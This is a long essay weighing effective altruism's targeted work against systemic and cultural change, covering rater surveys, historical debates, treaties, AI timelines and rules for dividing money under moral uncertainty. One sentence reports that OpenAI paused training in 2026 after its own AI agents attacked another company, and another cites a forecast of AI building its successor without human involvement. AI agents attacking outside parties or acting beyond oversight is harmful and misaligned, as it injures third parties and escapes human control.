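The volunteers also tried to measure how much systemic work effective altruists already do. They chose well-known organisations in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk, mostly from a German donation platform's list. Raters read each organisation's website and answered 17 questions about it on a scale from 0 to 3. The final analysis covers 16 organisations, each with three to six ratings.

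The average score was 1.4. Organisations scored lowest on power, at 0.97, and higher on systems thinking (1.51) and root causes (1.59). Animal welfare groups averaged 1.5, catastrophic risk groups 1.3 and global health groups 1.1, but global health organisations received both the highest and the lowest scores.

These numbers are not very informative because the raters disagreed so much. Their agreement was only 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their answers to different questions about the same organisation tended to correlate. The volunteers take this as a sign that the questionnaire is coherent, but it could also mean that each rater's general impression of an organisation influenced all their answers about it.

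Seven organisations also rated themselves, apparently as far more systemic than the raters did. However, their form used a scale from 0 to 2, and the volunteers multiplied the answers by 1.5 to make them comparable. The volunteers warn that this may have inflated the results. The table shows the scores with the multiplication reversed.

| | Outside raters | Self-ratings, multiplied by 1.5 | Self-ratings as given |
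|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Systems thinking | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Root causes | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

On the original numbers, the organisations rated themselves lower than the raters did on two of the three dimensions. Neither version is clearly right, because 2 was the top mark on only one of the two forms.

Scoring organisations from their websites creates a further difficulty. An organisation earned points for describing a root cause, so one that changed a law without publicising it could score lower than one that wrote well about injustice. An organisation could also earn points for supporting disadvantaged groups among its staff, which may be admirable but is weak evidence that it makes a pandemic less likely.

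The volunteers have high confidence that systemic change is important, medium confidence that it is moderately tractable and low confidence that it is neglected. They draw no general conclusions from the survey, but in their final post they invite grant-makers to use their criteria as guidelines. For now, the results would depend heavily on who did the rating.

### An older dispute

The argument goes back at least to Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 review of a book by MacAskill. She complained that effective altruists leave the world's institutions alone and are interested in power only so that they can work alongside it. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He valued her attempt at £8m, based on his estimate of the resources an MP controls and the historical one-in-thirty odds that a politically ambitious student on her course would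 become an MP. Srinivasan asked how the same method would apply to an anti-capitalist revolutionary. She suspected that people with less conventional ambitions would not get the same approval, because nobody can put a value or a probability on an unrecognisably different world.

She accepted that an effective altruist could in principle support a revolution. Her more damaging point is that as the figures become less certain, people rely more on common sense, and effective altruists have less that is distinctive to offer. This applies equally to existential risk.

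Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had already answered the general complaint that July. He listed effective altruists working on immigration, criminal justice and the regulation of new technology, and said he would like to see a price on carbon and better international control of disease. He preferred gradual reform because, in his reading of history, sudden, dramatic changes usually turn out worse, but he was willing to reconsider given contrary evidence.

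Wiblin's examples refute the claim that effective altruists ignore institutions, but they don't answer Srinivasan, who had more radical change in mind. The EA Forum's reference page *Systemic change* makes the same distinction, noting that effective altruists work on political reform but seldom try to overthrow capitalism or abolish private property. People may also be biased towards systemic change. 80,000 Hours' *Systemic change becomes non-systemic change and vice versa* quotes its author's friend, who thinks that nearly everyone would rather treat the causes of poverty than the symptoms, even if there were strong evidence that both approaches worked.

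Scott Alexander's *Beware Systemic Change* (2015) is more hostile to systemic work. Much of it is a dialogue in which Bob warns Alice about politics. Bob imagines effective altruists raising $10m for the Democrats and $10m for the Republicans. The donations cancel out, and $20m that could have treated the sick is gone. Alice replies that effective altruists would mostly support the same side. Bob answers that they might all choose the wrong side, as many educated people did when they admired Stalin's Soviet Union or supported eugenics.

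Bob's main example is Friedrich Engels, who took a job in his father's company so that he could support Karl Marx. Bob considers this brilliant philanthropy, because Engels funded the most influential thinker of his time, but says it was disastrous because it led to mass murder on a global scale. (Wiblin and Srinivasan also cite Engels.) One such case can outweigh many successes. If 199 reforms each do 1 unit of good and the 200th does 500 units of harm, the average reform does about 1.5 units of harm.

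This is a good reason to be careful, but narrow technical fixes can follow the same pattern. In the 1920s the American engineer Thomas Midgley cured engine knock by adding lead to petrol, then helped develop CFCs as a safer refrigerant. Both solved the problem he was working on but did harm around the world. The danger seems to come from acting on a huge scale in ways that are hard to reverse, whether with a chemical or an ideology.

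Alexander later added a note saying he was no longer sure he agreed with this part of the essay. He stood by a second worry, that politics would divide the movement and put off recruits. He had seen people threaten to leave effective altruism because a conference added meat to its menu. But he thought other considerations might outweigh this worry.

One of his assumptions has become less accurate. He treated AI risk as uncontroversial in the sense that people who thought it silly were happy to let others work on it. That may still be true of technical research. But a law that delays a company's next AI system costs its investors money, which gives them good reason to fight it. Anyone who wants such a law is now in the kind of contest that Bob recommends avoiding.

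### Comparing the records

The two approaches can be compared more fairly by looking at what each effort changed, whether the change would have happened anyway, how long it lasted and what harm it did. Otherwise, it is easy to compare the best results of one approach with the vaguest hopes of the other.

Effective altruists often cite cage-free campaigns, in which activists press supermarkets and restaurants to stop buying eggs from caged hens. About 40% of laying hens in the United States lived outside cages by 2024, up from less than 10% in 2015. A commenter on *What is integral altruism?* contrasts these campaigns with the rest of the vegan movement, which the commenter says was failing to win over individuals or was developing theories about an imminent change in public thinking. This is the closest the debate comes to directly comparing institutional and cultural work, but it is only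 one person's summary. The two kinds of work may also not be independent, since supermarkets give in partly because someone has already persuaded their customers to dislike cages.

These campaigns are systemic in that they change how a whole industry buys eggs, but they leave the system of animal farming in place. In a forum guide to systems thinking, Smith, Singleton and colleagues observe that advocates push for better conditions on factory farms while industrial animal agriculture persists.

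Lead paint is a clearer case. A commenter on *Lewis Bollard and the EA of systems change* calls the Lead Exposure Elimination Project probably the best example of systems change in effective altruism. The charity tests paint on sale in poorer countries, takes the results to governments and helps manufacturers change their ingredients. Its goal is as narrow as any in the movement, but it works by changing laws and industries. The 2026 series also uses lead as an example, and describes a deeper level of change at which societies would find it unthinkable to impose such risks on anyone. That would be welcome, but governments had removed lead from petrol for cars in every country by 2021 without it.

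Effective altruism's successes include both targeted and systemic work. The more important distinction is between changing particular rules, which effective altruists have done with some success, and changing a whole culture, which they have hardly tried.

The best-known cases of international coordination were mostly the work of scientists, diplomats and officials, so neither camp can claim credit for them. The cases still show what is possible and how long it takes.

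| Treaty | Early warning or proposal | Agreement | Years between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Montreal Protocol) | 1974 | 1987 | 13 | Production of CFCs has almost ended |
| Nuclear proliferation | 1958 | 1968 | 10 | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
| Chemical weapons | 1980 | 1993 | 13 | The last declared stockpile was gone by 2023 |

The first dates in the rows are when chemists warned about CFCs, when Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations, and when negotiators set up a working group on a chemical weapons ban. Different starting points would give different intervals.

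All three treaties have flaws. Syria used nerve gas after joining the chemical weapons ban, and North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built a bomb. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the treaties. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but American promises to defend allies probably did as much as the nuclear treaty to prevent this.

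The treaties still support the objection from Diego's critic that countries can coordinate without a new culture. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the nuclear treaty in the middle of the Cold War and remained rivals for another two decades. But the treaties are weaker evidence about AI. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Many armies had come to see gas as a poor weapon. AI companies, however, expect enormous profits from their product and have no harmless substitute to sell.

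Metacrisis groups have much less to show. When someone in the discussion of integral altruism asked what wins the metacrisis movement had achieved, an advocate who wants to connect it with effective altruism replied that it had none yet, at least by effective altruists' standards, and was mostly in "diagnosis mode". The advocate mentioned three beginnings of a solution: Perspectiva's "antidebates", which aim to improve how groups reason together; the "developmental spaces" with which the organisation Life Itself hopes to change culture; and Schmachtenberger's third attractor.

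The questioner distrusted any plan that needs large parts of society to behave differently, because this very rarely happens. The advocate answered that nobody expects one community or workshop to solve the metacrisis. The advocate saw each as a bet that many other people will reach similar conclusions and act in similar ways, and that larger changes will emerge from this. The advocate added that AI safety also depends on many kinds of work that no single plan captures.

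The comparison is fair up to a point, but an AI safety researcher can at least test whether a technique works on today's models. Metacrisis groups could run similar tests. For example, Perspectiva could randomly assign people to an antidebate or an ordinary debate, then see which group better explains its opponents' views. If the antidebate group did no better, that would be a reason to try something else, although a better result wouldn't show that antidebates reduce existential risk.

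Systems thinking has a better record outside the metacrisis scene. Wagner, who otherwise complained that these communities produce few concrete actions, credited systems thinkers with several practical methods. One is adaptive management, which the ecologist C.S. Holling developed in 1978 for systems that nobody fully understands. In its active form, managers try several competing policies at once, including some they expect to do worse, to learn how the system works. A fishery might set different catch limits in different bays. Governments could test laboratory rules in the same way, but not a global ban on some kind of AI, because no region would be left under a different policy for comparison.

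### Counting the failures

An account of effective altruism also has to include what went wrong. Mounk's *The Problem with Effective Altruism* describes Bankman-Fried as one of the philosophy's early champions, and MacAskill had encouraged him as a student to earn money in order to give it away. When FTX failed, about $8bn of its customers' money was missing. Effective altruists would have counted his donations as a success of theirs, so to be consistent they must also count at least some of the harm, although they can reply that he might have committed fraud in any career.

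The charge about AI is potentially far more serious. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30m to OpenAI, and several people with ties to effective altruism later helped to found Anthropic. If this sped up the AI race, it may have undone the benefit of the movement's safety research. For example, if that research cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent but a faster race then raised it to 11, effective altruism would have made the world more dangerous overall. Defenders can argue that others would have built the same systems slightly later and with less care. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the research lowered the risk or how much any acceleration raised it.

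The metacrisis groups have had no wins and no large failures. That record isn't necessarily worse than effective altruism's, because it would be better than one in which failures exceeded wins. Wagner thinks effective altruists' bias towards action has done more good than harm. That seems likely for global health, where the benefits are easier to measure, but it is an open question for AI.

Caution alone would not have been much safer, though, because if safety-minded people had stayed out of AI, they would have avoided the blame without necessarily slowing anyone else.

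### The heart attack

In the forum dialogue about the metacrisis, Amina objects to Diego's plan for a new culture. She says advanced AI will arrive in the next couple of years, which leaves no time to fix society first. She compares his plan to prescribing a low-fat diet to a patient who is having a heart attack and needs a defibrillator.

To illustrate the objection, suppose that a cultural programme needs 15 years to work, a little longer than the treaties took, and that there is a 30 per cent chance that the decisive period for AI comes later than that. If the programme does nothing until it is complete, it helps in only 30 per cent of cases. To match the expected benefit of a programme that works now, its benefit in those cases must be about 3.3 times as large (1 ÷ 0.3).

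This also makes Diego's case harder to defend. On the earlier rough figures, the metacrisis was about 17 times as good a target as AI safety before considering tractability. Multiplying by 0.3 reduces this advantage to about 5 times. For the metacrisis to remain the better target, the same percentage increase in effort would have to solve more than a fifth as large a share of it as of AI risk, rather than more than a seventeenth.

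The 30 per cent figure is invented, and published forecasts suggest very different ones. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its expert panel gave artificial general intelligence an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. These figures imply a 60 per cent chance that no such system will have arrived by 2050, which is the 20 per cent chance that it does not arrive this century plus half of the remaining 80 per cent.

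Forecasters on Metaculus expect it sooner. In July 2026 their median date for the "first general AI system", which among other things must be able to assemble a model car, was October 2032. Their median for "weakly general AI", which has to pass an easier set of tests, was August 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast about a different event. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

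A 15-year programme that starts now will finish in 2041. The table shows what each forecast implies if the event it describes marks the decisive period.

| Forecast | Chance that the event comes after 2041 | Effect the 15-year programme needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | At least 60% | At most 1.7 times |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | At most 50% | At least 2 times |
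| Clark, AI that builds its successor | At most 40% | At least 2.5 times |

The last two rows are only limits. Someone who thinks, as Clark does, that AI will probably build its own successor by 2028 is unlikely to assign anything close to 40 per cent to the years after 2041. If they assigned 5 per cent, the programme would need to be 20 times as effective.

There are reasons to doubt both ends of the range. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Clark helps to run a company that benefits when people think AI is advancing quickly. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. A four-month doubling means an eightfold increase each year. This measured trend does not show when AI would become decisive, and people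 who accept the trend still disagree about which tasks would make AI decisive.

The decisive period may also not coincide with the arrival of general AI. If the rules for AI companies can still be changed ten years after general AI appears, a slow programme has more time than the table suggests. But if the first company to build it gains a permanent advantage, the important decisions come earlier.

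### Can slow work catch up?

One of Diego's three replies to Amina is that culture can change much faster than she thinks. The best evidence for this, stronger than his example of an internet craze, is polling on same-sex marriage. Gallup found that 27 per cent of Americans supported it in 1996 and 53 per cent in 2011. Support grew remarkably fast for a matter on which people had strong feelings, but it still took 15 years to reach a majority. The change also concerned one question, while Diego wants people to rethink rivalry, technology and material progress all at once. Campaigners for women's suffrage in the United States needed 72 years, from the Seneca Falls convention in 1848 to the constitutional amendment of 1920.

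Institutions sometimes act faster after a shock. Governments closed borders and schools within weeks in 2020, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its own AI agents had attacked another company. Neither required a change in culture. People who already have a proposal ready have an advantage after such shocks, and a draft law is easier to prepare than a new philosophy of progress.

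Diego next replies that AI itself could speed up cultural change, for instance by helping negotiators draft agreements or helping citizens understand each other's arguments. But if AI makes everything happen twice as fast, a programme that was going to be late will still be late, so AI has to speed up cultural change more than it speeds up its own development. Many of the delays in diplomacy also come from mistrust and conflicting interests, which faster drafting does not remove. And everyone can use the same tools, so if AI helps campaigners persuade people to favour caution, it can also help companies persuade them to favour speed, which is a new form of Bob's $20m problem.

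His remaining reply, which is the strongest, is that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so some people should prepare for the possibility that it takes decades. This argument holds even if culture changes slowly, as long as long timelines are reasonably likely and too few people are preparing for them. One forum commenter who expected advanced AI soon said that changing society's incentives would probably be their top priority if they expected it later, and found it strange that more effective altruists with longer timelines weren't interested.

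A slow programme is also worth more if it does some good along the way. Suppose the 15-year programme delivers a third of its benefit after five years, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the decisive period comes later than that. In 30 per cent of cases it delivers everything and in another 30 per cent it delivers a third, for an average of 40 per cent of the full benefit. The effect it needs then falls from 3.3 to 2.5 times. One campaigner on AI risk describes building a strategy that takes perhaps three to six years longer than the alternatives but produces benefits throughout. The campaigner says colleagues dismiss it because they think everything will be over within three years, and suspects they prefer the fantasy of a viral video.

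Targeted work can also be too slow. The heart attack comparison assumes that AI safety, like a defibrillator, works at once, but an alignment technique that needs ten years of research will also miss an early deadline. A law that requires companies to report dangerous tests might take two years, even though it changes an institution. The timing objection depends on how soon a project starts to reduce risk, and some systemic projects do that sooner than some technical ones.

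Career stage also matters. A student who needs six years of training before doing useful research can do little about a crisis in 2028, whichever field they choose, so it makes sense for them to choose as though there will be more time.

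## How should resources be divided when worldviews disagree?

A donor who doesn't know whether institutions can change before advanced AI arrives can divide the money between work that assumes they can and work that assumes they can't. Large funders have spent more than a decade working out how to make such divisions. The main difficulty is deciding how much to give to an idea that is probably wrong but would matter enormously if it were right.

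### Several models instead of one

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted two ways of making such decisions in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, makes a best guess at each number in it and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Ranking risks by scale, neglectedness and tractability usually works this way. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits how much an uncertain one can count, however large the benefit it implies.

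Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might help humanity to colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then halves the vaccine estimate twice to allow for overstated evidence and weak management. They cut the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and then 95 per cent, because the calculation is speculative, the organisation may be worse, experts prefer vaccines, and charities like the vaccine one have a better record. Overall, this divides the vaccine estimate by 4 and the space estimate by 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is quite possible when the estimate counts everyone who might ever live on other planets. A cluster thinker would treat the calculation as a small point in favour of space research and choose vaccines, since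 all the more reliable evidence supports them.

One missing or badly estimated number can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Karnofsky compares someone relying on such a chain to a drunk person who has thought of an excellent argument for jumping from a height. The drunk person should distrust the argument even without finding a flaw in it, because any correction they made would come from the same impaired judgement.

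He nevertheless thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, which exposes people's assumptions and produces ideas that convention would suppress. He admits that he first resisted longtermists' views on global catastrophic risks, and took them more seriously after learning how much research was behind them. This shows a drawback that cluster thinking can have, since someone who relied on conventional opinion in 2014 would probably have given AI safety very little. Cluster thinking also gives no rule for setting the limit, so one cluster thinker might give AI safety 5 per cent of a budget and another 50.

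### Worldview diversification

In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) applied similar reasoning to Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run at the time. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of very debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping poor people now, protecting farm animals or preventing global catastrophes.

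The argument relies on strong uncertainty and diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, a field such as AI risk would achieve only about twice as much with ten times the money. Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten worldviews. The first unit of money does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 under each of the others. Putting all the money into the best worldview does 10 units of good (twice 5), while giving one unit of money to each does 14 (5 + 9).

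On the same assumptions, concentrating the money becomes the better choice once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest. Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns probably don't justify dividing the money when one option is better by orders of magnitude. Many effective altruists think existential risk is better by that much, so this argument won't persuade them to divide the money unless they also doubt their estimate.

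Karnofsky's other main argument doesn't depend on a common measure of good. He imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone with a vast fortune should fund everyone's most important causes until returns diminish. The rich person would lose about half of what the money could have achieved by their own standards, and the others would gain far more than that. A funder with a varied portfolio also builds expertise in several fields, so it can change direction quickly. Karnofsky does not recommend diversifying to people who give $100,000 a year or less, or who are highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

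In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy described a plan to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It also defended funding a rare, outstanding opportunity under one worldview even when ordinary grants under another look better on a common scale.

### One budget, four answers

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of rule matters. A donor has 100 units of money to divide between AI safety work and systemic work. Under worldview A, technical research makes AI much safer. Under worldview B, this research does slight harm by speeding up the AI race, and changing institutions helps instead.

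| | Credence | Value of a unit of AI safety work | Value of a unit of systemic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview A | 80% | 10 | 1 |
| Worldview B | 20% | −1 | 5 |

The calculation assumes that a point of value means the same under both worldviews and, for now, that returns don't diminish.

To maximise expected value, the donor weights each payoff by their credence in the corresponding worldview. A unit of AI safety work is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1), or 7.8, and a unit of systemic work is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8. Every unit has a higher expected value in AI safety, so the donor allocates all 100 there.

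A donor who divides the money in proportion to their credence in each worldview spends each share according to that worldview's priorities. Worldview A's 80 units go to AI safety and worldview B's 20 go to systemic work.

A donor who maximises the worst case wants the lower of the two totals to be as high as possible. If *x* units go to AI safety, the total is 10*x* + (100 − *x*) = 100 + 9*x* under A and −*x* + 5(100 − *x*) = 500 − 6*x* under B. Moving money to AI safety raises the total under A and lowers it under B, so the lower total is highest when the two are equal. That gives 15*x* = 400, or about 27 units for AI safety and 73 for systemic work.

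A donor can also minimise the greatest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best total possible under the true worldview. The best totals are 1,000 under A and 500 under B, so the regrets are 900 − 9*x* and 6*x* respectively. The greatest regret is smallest when the two are equal, at *x* = 60.

| Rule | AI safety | Systemic work | Total if A is true | Total if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
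| Maximise expected value | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | −100 |
| Divide by credence | 80 | 20 | 820 | 20 |
| Minimise the greatest regret | 60 | 40 | 640 | 140 |
| Maximise the worst case | 27 | 73 | 340 | 340 |

Dividing by credence ignores the stakes, so a donor would choose 80 to 20 even if worldview A favoured AI safety only slightly. Maximising the worst case ignores credence, so a donor would give systemic work 73 units even if worldview B had only a 1 per cent chance of being true. Maximising expected value accounts for both, but its answer can change abruptly. Everything stays in AI safety until the credence in A drops to 40 per cent, and below that everything moves to systemic work.

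Diminishing returns make this change much less abrupt. If the payoffs are for each doubling of the money spent, and nobody else funds either kind of work, the donor maximises expected value by dividing the budget 7.8 to 1.8, or about 81% to 19%. This happens to be almost the same as dividing it by credence.

### Can the scales be compared?

Suppose someone multiplies both of worldview B's payoffs by ten, on the grounds that institutions will shape the whole future. AI safety work then has an expected value of 6 per unit and systemic work 10.8, so a donor who maximises expected value moves all the money to systemic work. A donor who maximises the worst case instead raises AI safety funding from 27 units to 71, because A's total is now the lower one across more of the possible splits. Dividing the money in proportion to credence still gives 80 units to AI safety and 20 to systemic work.

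If nothing determines how B's points convert into A's, the expected-value answer depends on an arbitrary choice of units. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes for donors, identifies this as the main disadvantage of adding up different moral theories' scores. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), MacAskill and Ord defend the expected-value approach to moral uncertainty, but only when all the views under consideration give comparable scores.

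In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes a common scale. For each moral theory, a person asks how much they would desire an option if the theory were true. The answers all measure one person's desires, so that person can weigh them against each other. This could help an individual donor, but it would help a foundation less, since its staff may have different desires and would still have to decide whose to use.

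The problem is milder when people disagree only about facts. If supporters of A and B both want to lower the chance of extinction, they can measure payoffs in percentage points of risk and calculate expected value as usual. The problem becomes serious when supporters of B also value things that A leaves out, such as the survival of a culture or an ecosystem.

Extreme views create another difficulty. Suppose the donor gives a 0.1 per cent credence to a third worldview under which a unit of AI safety work has a value of −10,000. The expected value of that work drops from 7.8 to about −2.2, so a view the donor considers almost certainly false now determines the result. Cluster thinkers avoid this by limiting that view's influence, and dividing the budget by credence would give the view only a thousandth of the money.

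### Parliaments and bargains

The Moral Parliament Tool from Rethink Priorities lets donors try out these rules. Each worldview gets delegates in proportion to the donor's credence in it, and the delegates vote or bargain over a budget.

No bargain is possible in the example above, because any change that improves the total under A worsens it under B. A bargain becomes possible if the donor adds a third project, such as a law that makes AI companies report dangerous tests, worth 7 per unit under A and 3 under B. Without a deal, the delegates spend 80 units on AI safety and 20 on systemic work, for totals of 820 under A and 20 under B. If they instead put 55 into AI safety and 45 into the law, the totals rise to 865 and 80. This deal is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains (45 × 60).

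Someone who maximised expected value would give the law no resources, because its expected value of 6.2 per unit is below AI safety's 7.8. Bargaining therefore helps projects that several camps think are good but none thinks is best. Such deals may be rare, because Rethink Priorities expects, as a rule of thumb, that delegates will compromise on a project only if each thinks it is at least half as good as their own favourite.

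Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism movement as a parliament, using a 2019 survey of its members' moral views and nine hypothetical projects. The delegates gave most to reducing global catastrophic risks when they followed the most popular worldview. They divided the money between AI and shrimp welfare when they maximised expected value, and chose shrimp welfare when they ranked the projects. Bargaining and approval voting spread the money widely. Rethink Priorities concluded that there was no clear favourite among the portfolios. Its staff found it hard to agree on the figures that describe each worldview and project, so the model is better for seeing what follows from a set of assumptions than for finding the right ones.

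In May 2026 Rethink Priorities opened a fund that uses this approach. Its model scores charitable funds under several worldviews, applies nine rules for combining the scores, and averages the results, weighted by how much the staff trust each rule. Weighting the four rules in the table above equally would give AI safety about 67 units and systemic work 33. Averaging doesn't establish which rule is correct, and someone still has to choose the weights, but anyone who disagrees with the weights can see and change them.

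The fund covers AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk alongside global health and animal welfare. It includes only funds with cost-effectiveness data that the staff can find or model. Work on changing culture would have difficulty meeting that condition, so it would get nothing under any of the nine rules.

### Robust plans and small experiments

Robust decision-making relies less than the methods so far on having a credence or a payoff for each worldview. Analysts test plans in many possible futures and look for a plan that does acceptably in nearly all of them, even if another has a higher average. In the worked example, the donor might insist on at least half of the best possible total under A and no net harm under B. Any division that gives AI safety between 45 and 83 units meets both conditions. Of the four rules, only dividing by credence and minimising regret produce such a division. The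 donor has to decide what counts as acceptable, but doesn't need to know how likely B is.

"Probe, sense, respond" is a method from complexity science that the consultant Dave Snowden popularised. People who can't predict how a system will behave run several small, varied experiments, observe the results, and expand or stop each experiment accordingly. The method resembles Holling's adaptive management.

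Supporters often present the method as an alternative to expected value, but an expected-value calculation can show why it works. Suppose a funder has $10m. A familiar project does 5 units of good per $1m. An unfamiliar one has a 10 per cent chance of doing 30 and otherwise does nothing, for an average of 3. If the funder could make only one choice, the familiar project would be better, and $10m would achieve 50. But the funder could spend $1m on a trial of the unfamiliar project and put the other $9m wherever the result suggested:

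- The trial itself does 3 units of good on average.
- There is a 10 per cent chance that it succeeds, and the remaining $9m then does 270.
- There is a 90 per cent chance that it fails, and the remaining $9m then does 45.

The average total is 3 + 27 + 40.5, or 70.5. The trial is worth paying for because most of the money is still available when the result comes in. With a budget of only $2m, the trial would raise the average from 10 to 10.5. Short AI timelines also make a trial less valuable, since they leave less time to use its result.

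The method is also safer for some projects than for others. A funder can end a training course that doesn't work, but nobody can easily undo an experiment that starts a new AI company, because the company's staff, investors and competitors will carry on.

### Cluelessness about long-run effects

All these methods run into trouble if nobody can tell whether an action will do good in the long run, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Some of this is harmless. A donor's phone call that delays a stranger by a minute may change whom the stranger meets, and so who is born a century later, but the donor has no more reason to expect a good change than a bad one. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes such cases from those in which there are real reasons on both sides. For example, a better way to train AI systems could prevent accidents, but it could also make AI more profitable and speed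 up the race to build it. The resulting systems could help doctors, but they could also help dictators. These effects don't obviously cancel out, and nobody knows how to add them up.

A donor in this position may be unable to give worldview A a more precise credence than "between 30 and 90 per cent". Maximising expected value then means spending everything on AI safety at one end of the range and everything on systemic work at the other. Dividing the money by credence has a similar problem, since worldview A could receive any share from 30 to 90 per cent. Dividing it does keep the donor active in both fields while people learn more, but it can't make the total effect positive if both kinds of work do harm.

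Cluster thinkers have a partial answer. GiveWell expects that nobody has thought of most of a donation's effects, and argues that common-sense morality and expert opinion often indicate whether those effects will be good or bad. For instance, the rule against fraud was a better guide to the effects of Bankman-Fried's plans than any estimate of the good his donations would do. But common-sense morality and expert opinion don't help a donor choose between AI safety and institutional reform, because both are honest work and experts disagree about them.

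Cautious rules can lead to paralysis. A clueless donor can always imagine a worldview under which both kinds of work do harm. If each unit is worth −1 under that view, the total is −100 however the donor divides the money between them, while unspent money scores 0. The donor would therefore get the best worst case by keeping the money, unless they could also imagine that doing nothing led to disaster. People who use robust decision-making can test only the futures they have thought of, and a one-year experiment shows only one year of effects.

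Cluelessness affects systemic work at least as much as targeted work, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It is a better reason to choose reversible projects and to avoid outcomes, such as extinction, that leave nobody to correct a mistake.

### Is omission the main mistake?

The April 2026 forum essay that contrasts instrumental and relational worldviews is mainly about what funders leave out. Its author expected money for AI safety to grow very quickly, partly because Anthropic was preparing to go public. The author argues that as money goes from scarce to plentiful, the greatest danger shifts from funding the wrong things to missing good projects because they don't fit the funders' tests. Grant-makers have to justify a grant before they make it, which favours work with results they can specify in advance. The author lists citizens' assemblies, campaign-finance reform and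 mindfulness training for AI safety researchers among the neglected options.

The essay makes four main proposals:

- Give small budgets to "regrantors", individuals who choose grants themselves, as the funding platform Manifund does.
- Bring people with different backgrounds together for one to three months to develop projects that none of them would have thought of alone.
- Set the criteria for success at the time of funding instead of requiring them in the application.
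- Train a more varied group of grant-makers through fellowships of three to six months.

Funders would review each project after 6 to 12 months and expand those that had produced unexpected value.

The author is right that a failed experiment costs less when the best familiar projects already have enough money, but it still costs something, because the funder could save the money or spend it on another cause. A harmful project is also just as harmful when money is plentiful. And the plentiful funding may not last. The author notes that MacAskill made a similar point about omission during the funding boom of 2022, but much of that money was Bankman-Fried's and was gone by the end of the year.

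It is less clear that funders ignore these projects because they are hard to assess in advance. Open Philanthropy says it sometimes bets on ideas with "little in the way of clear evidential support", hoping that a few huge successes will make up for many failures. Citizens' assemblies and campaign-finance reform are also easy to describe. Funders may have considered them and judged them unlikely to work, or may face legal limits. Rethink Priorities, for example, excludes political giving because of its charitable status, but has commissioned a review of non-partisan work to protect democracy. Mindfulness training is a better example of the author's point, since nobody can predict what a calmer researcher will discover.

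The essay calls its approach a direct application of portfolio theory, the study of how investors spread risk. The comparison works only under some conditions. Suppose a funder backs ten projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. If their results are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If they all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, the chance is only 10 per cent. The average number of successes is one in both cases. Independence matters a great deal if one success is enough, as it might be if any of ten methods could make AI safe. It matters much less if each success adds to the total good, because a funder who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer independent projects.

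The projects must also have some value. Ten independent projects, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, have only about a 1 per cent chance of producing any success, and the money spent on the failures is lost. In the trial example, ten different $1m trials of unfamiliar projects would do 30 units of good on average before anyone acted on the results, compared with 50 for the familiar project. The funder would have to learn enough from the trials to make up the 20-unit difference.

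Unfamiliar projects may also not be independent of each other. The essay suggests finding suitable people through Integral Altruism and a similar community, Second Renaissance. Five regrantors from one such community might differ from most effective altruists but share each other's blind spots. The funder would then have added one new bet rather than five.

### Who would judge success?

The author distinguishes this proposal from worldview diversification, which they see as dividing money among people who value different things but judge evidence in much the same way. This is a little unfair to Karnofsky, whose definition of a worldview includes disagreements about method. However, Karnofsky concedes that his organisation applied the same kind of reasoning to all its causes, which limited how much it could learn from their combined record.

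Diversifying over values is easier because people can agree on what happened. An advocate for hens and someone who cares nothing for them can agree on how many hens have left their cages and how many children a vaccine has saved. They disagree only about how much these results matter, so each can have a budget and report on it in terms the other understands.

People who judge evidence differently may disagree about what a grant achieved. Suppose a funder pays for a retreat at which AI safety researchers meditate together. The participants say they now see their field more clearly, but they publish the same kind of papers as before. One person counts the retreat as a success because the participants have direct knowledge of the change, while another counts it as a failure because nobody else can detect one. If the funder's usual staff decide who is right, they may reject the work that the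 new budget was meant to support, but if the organisers decide, they are judging their own project.

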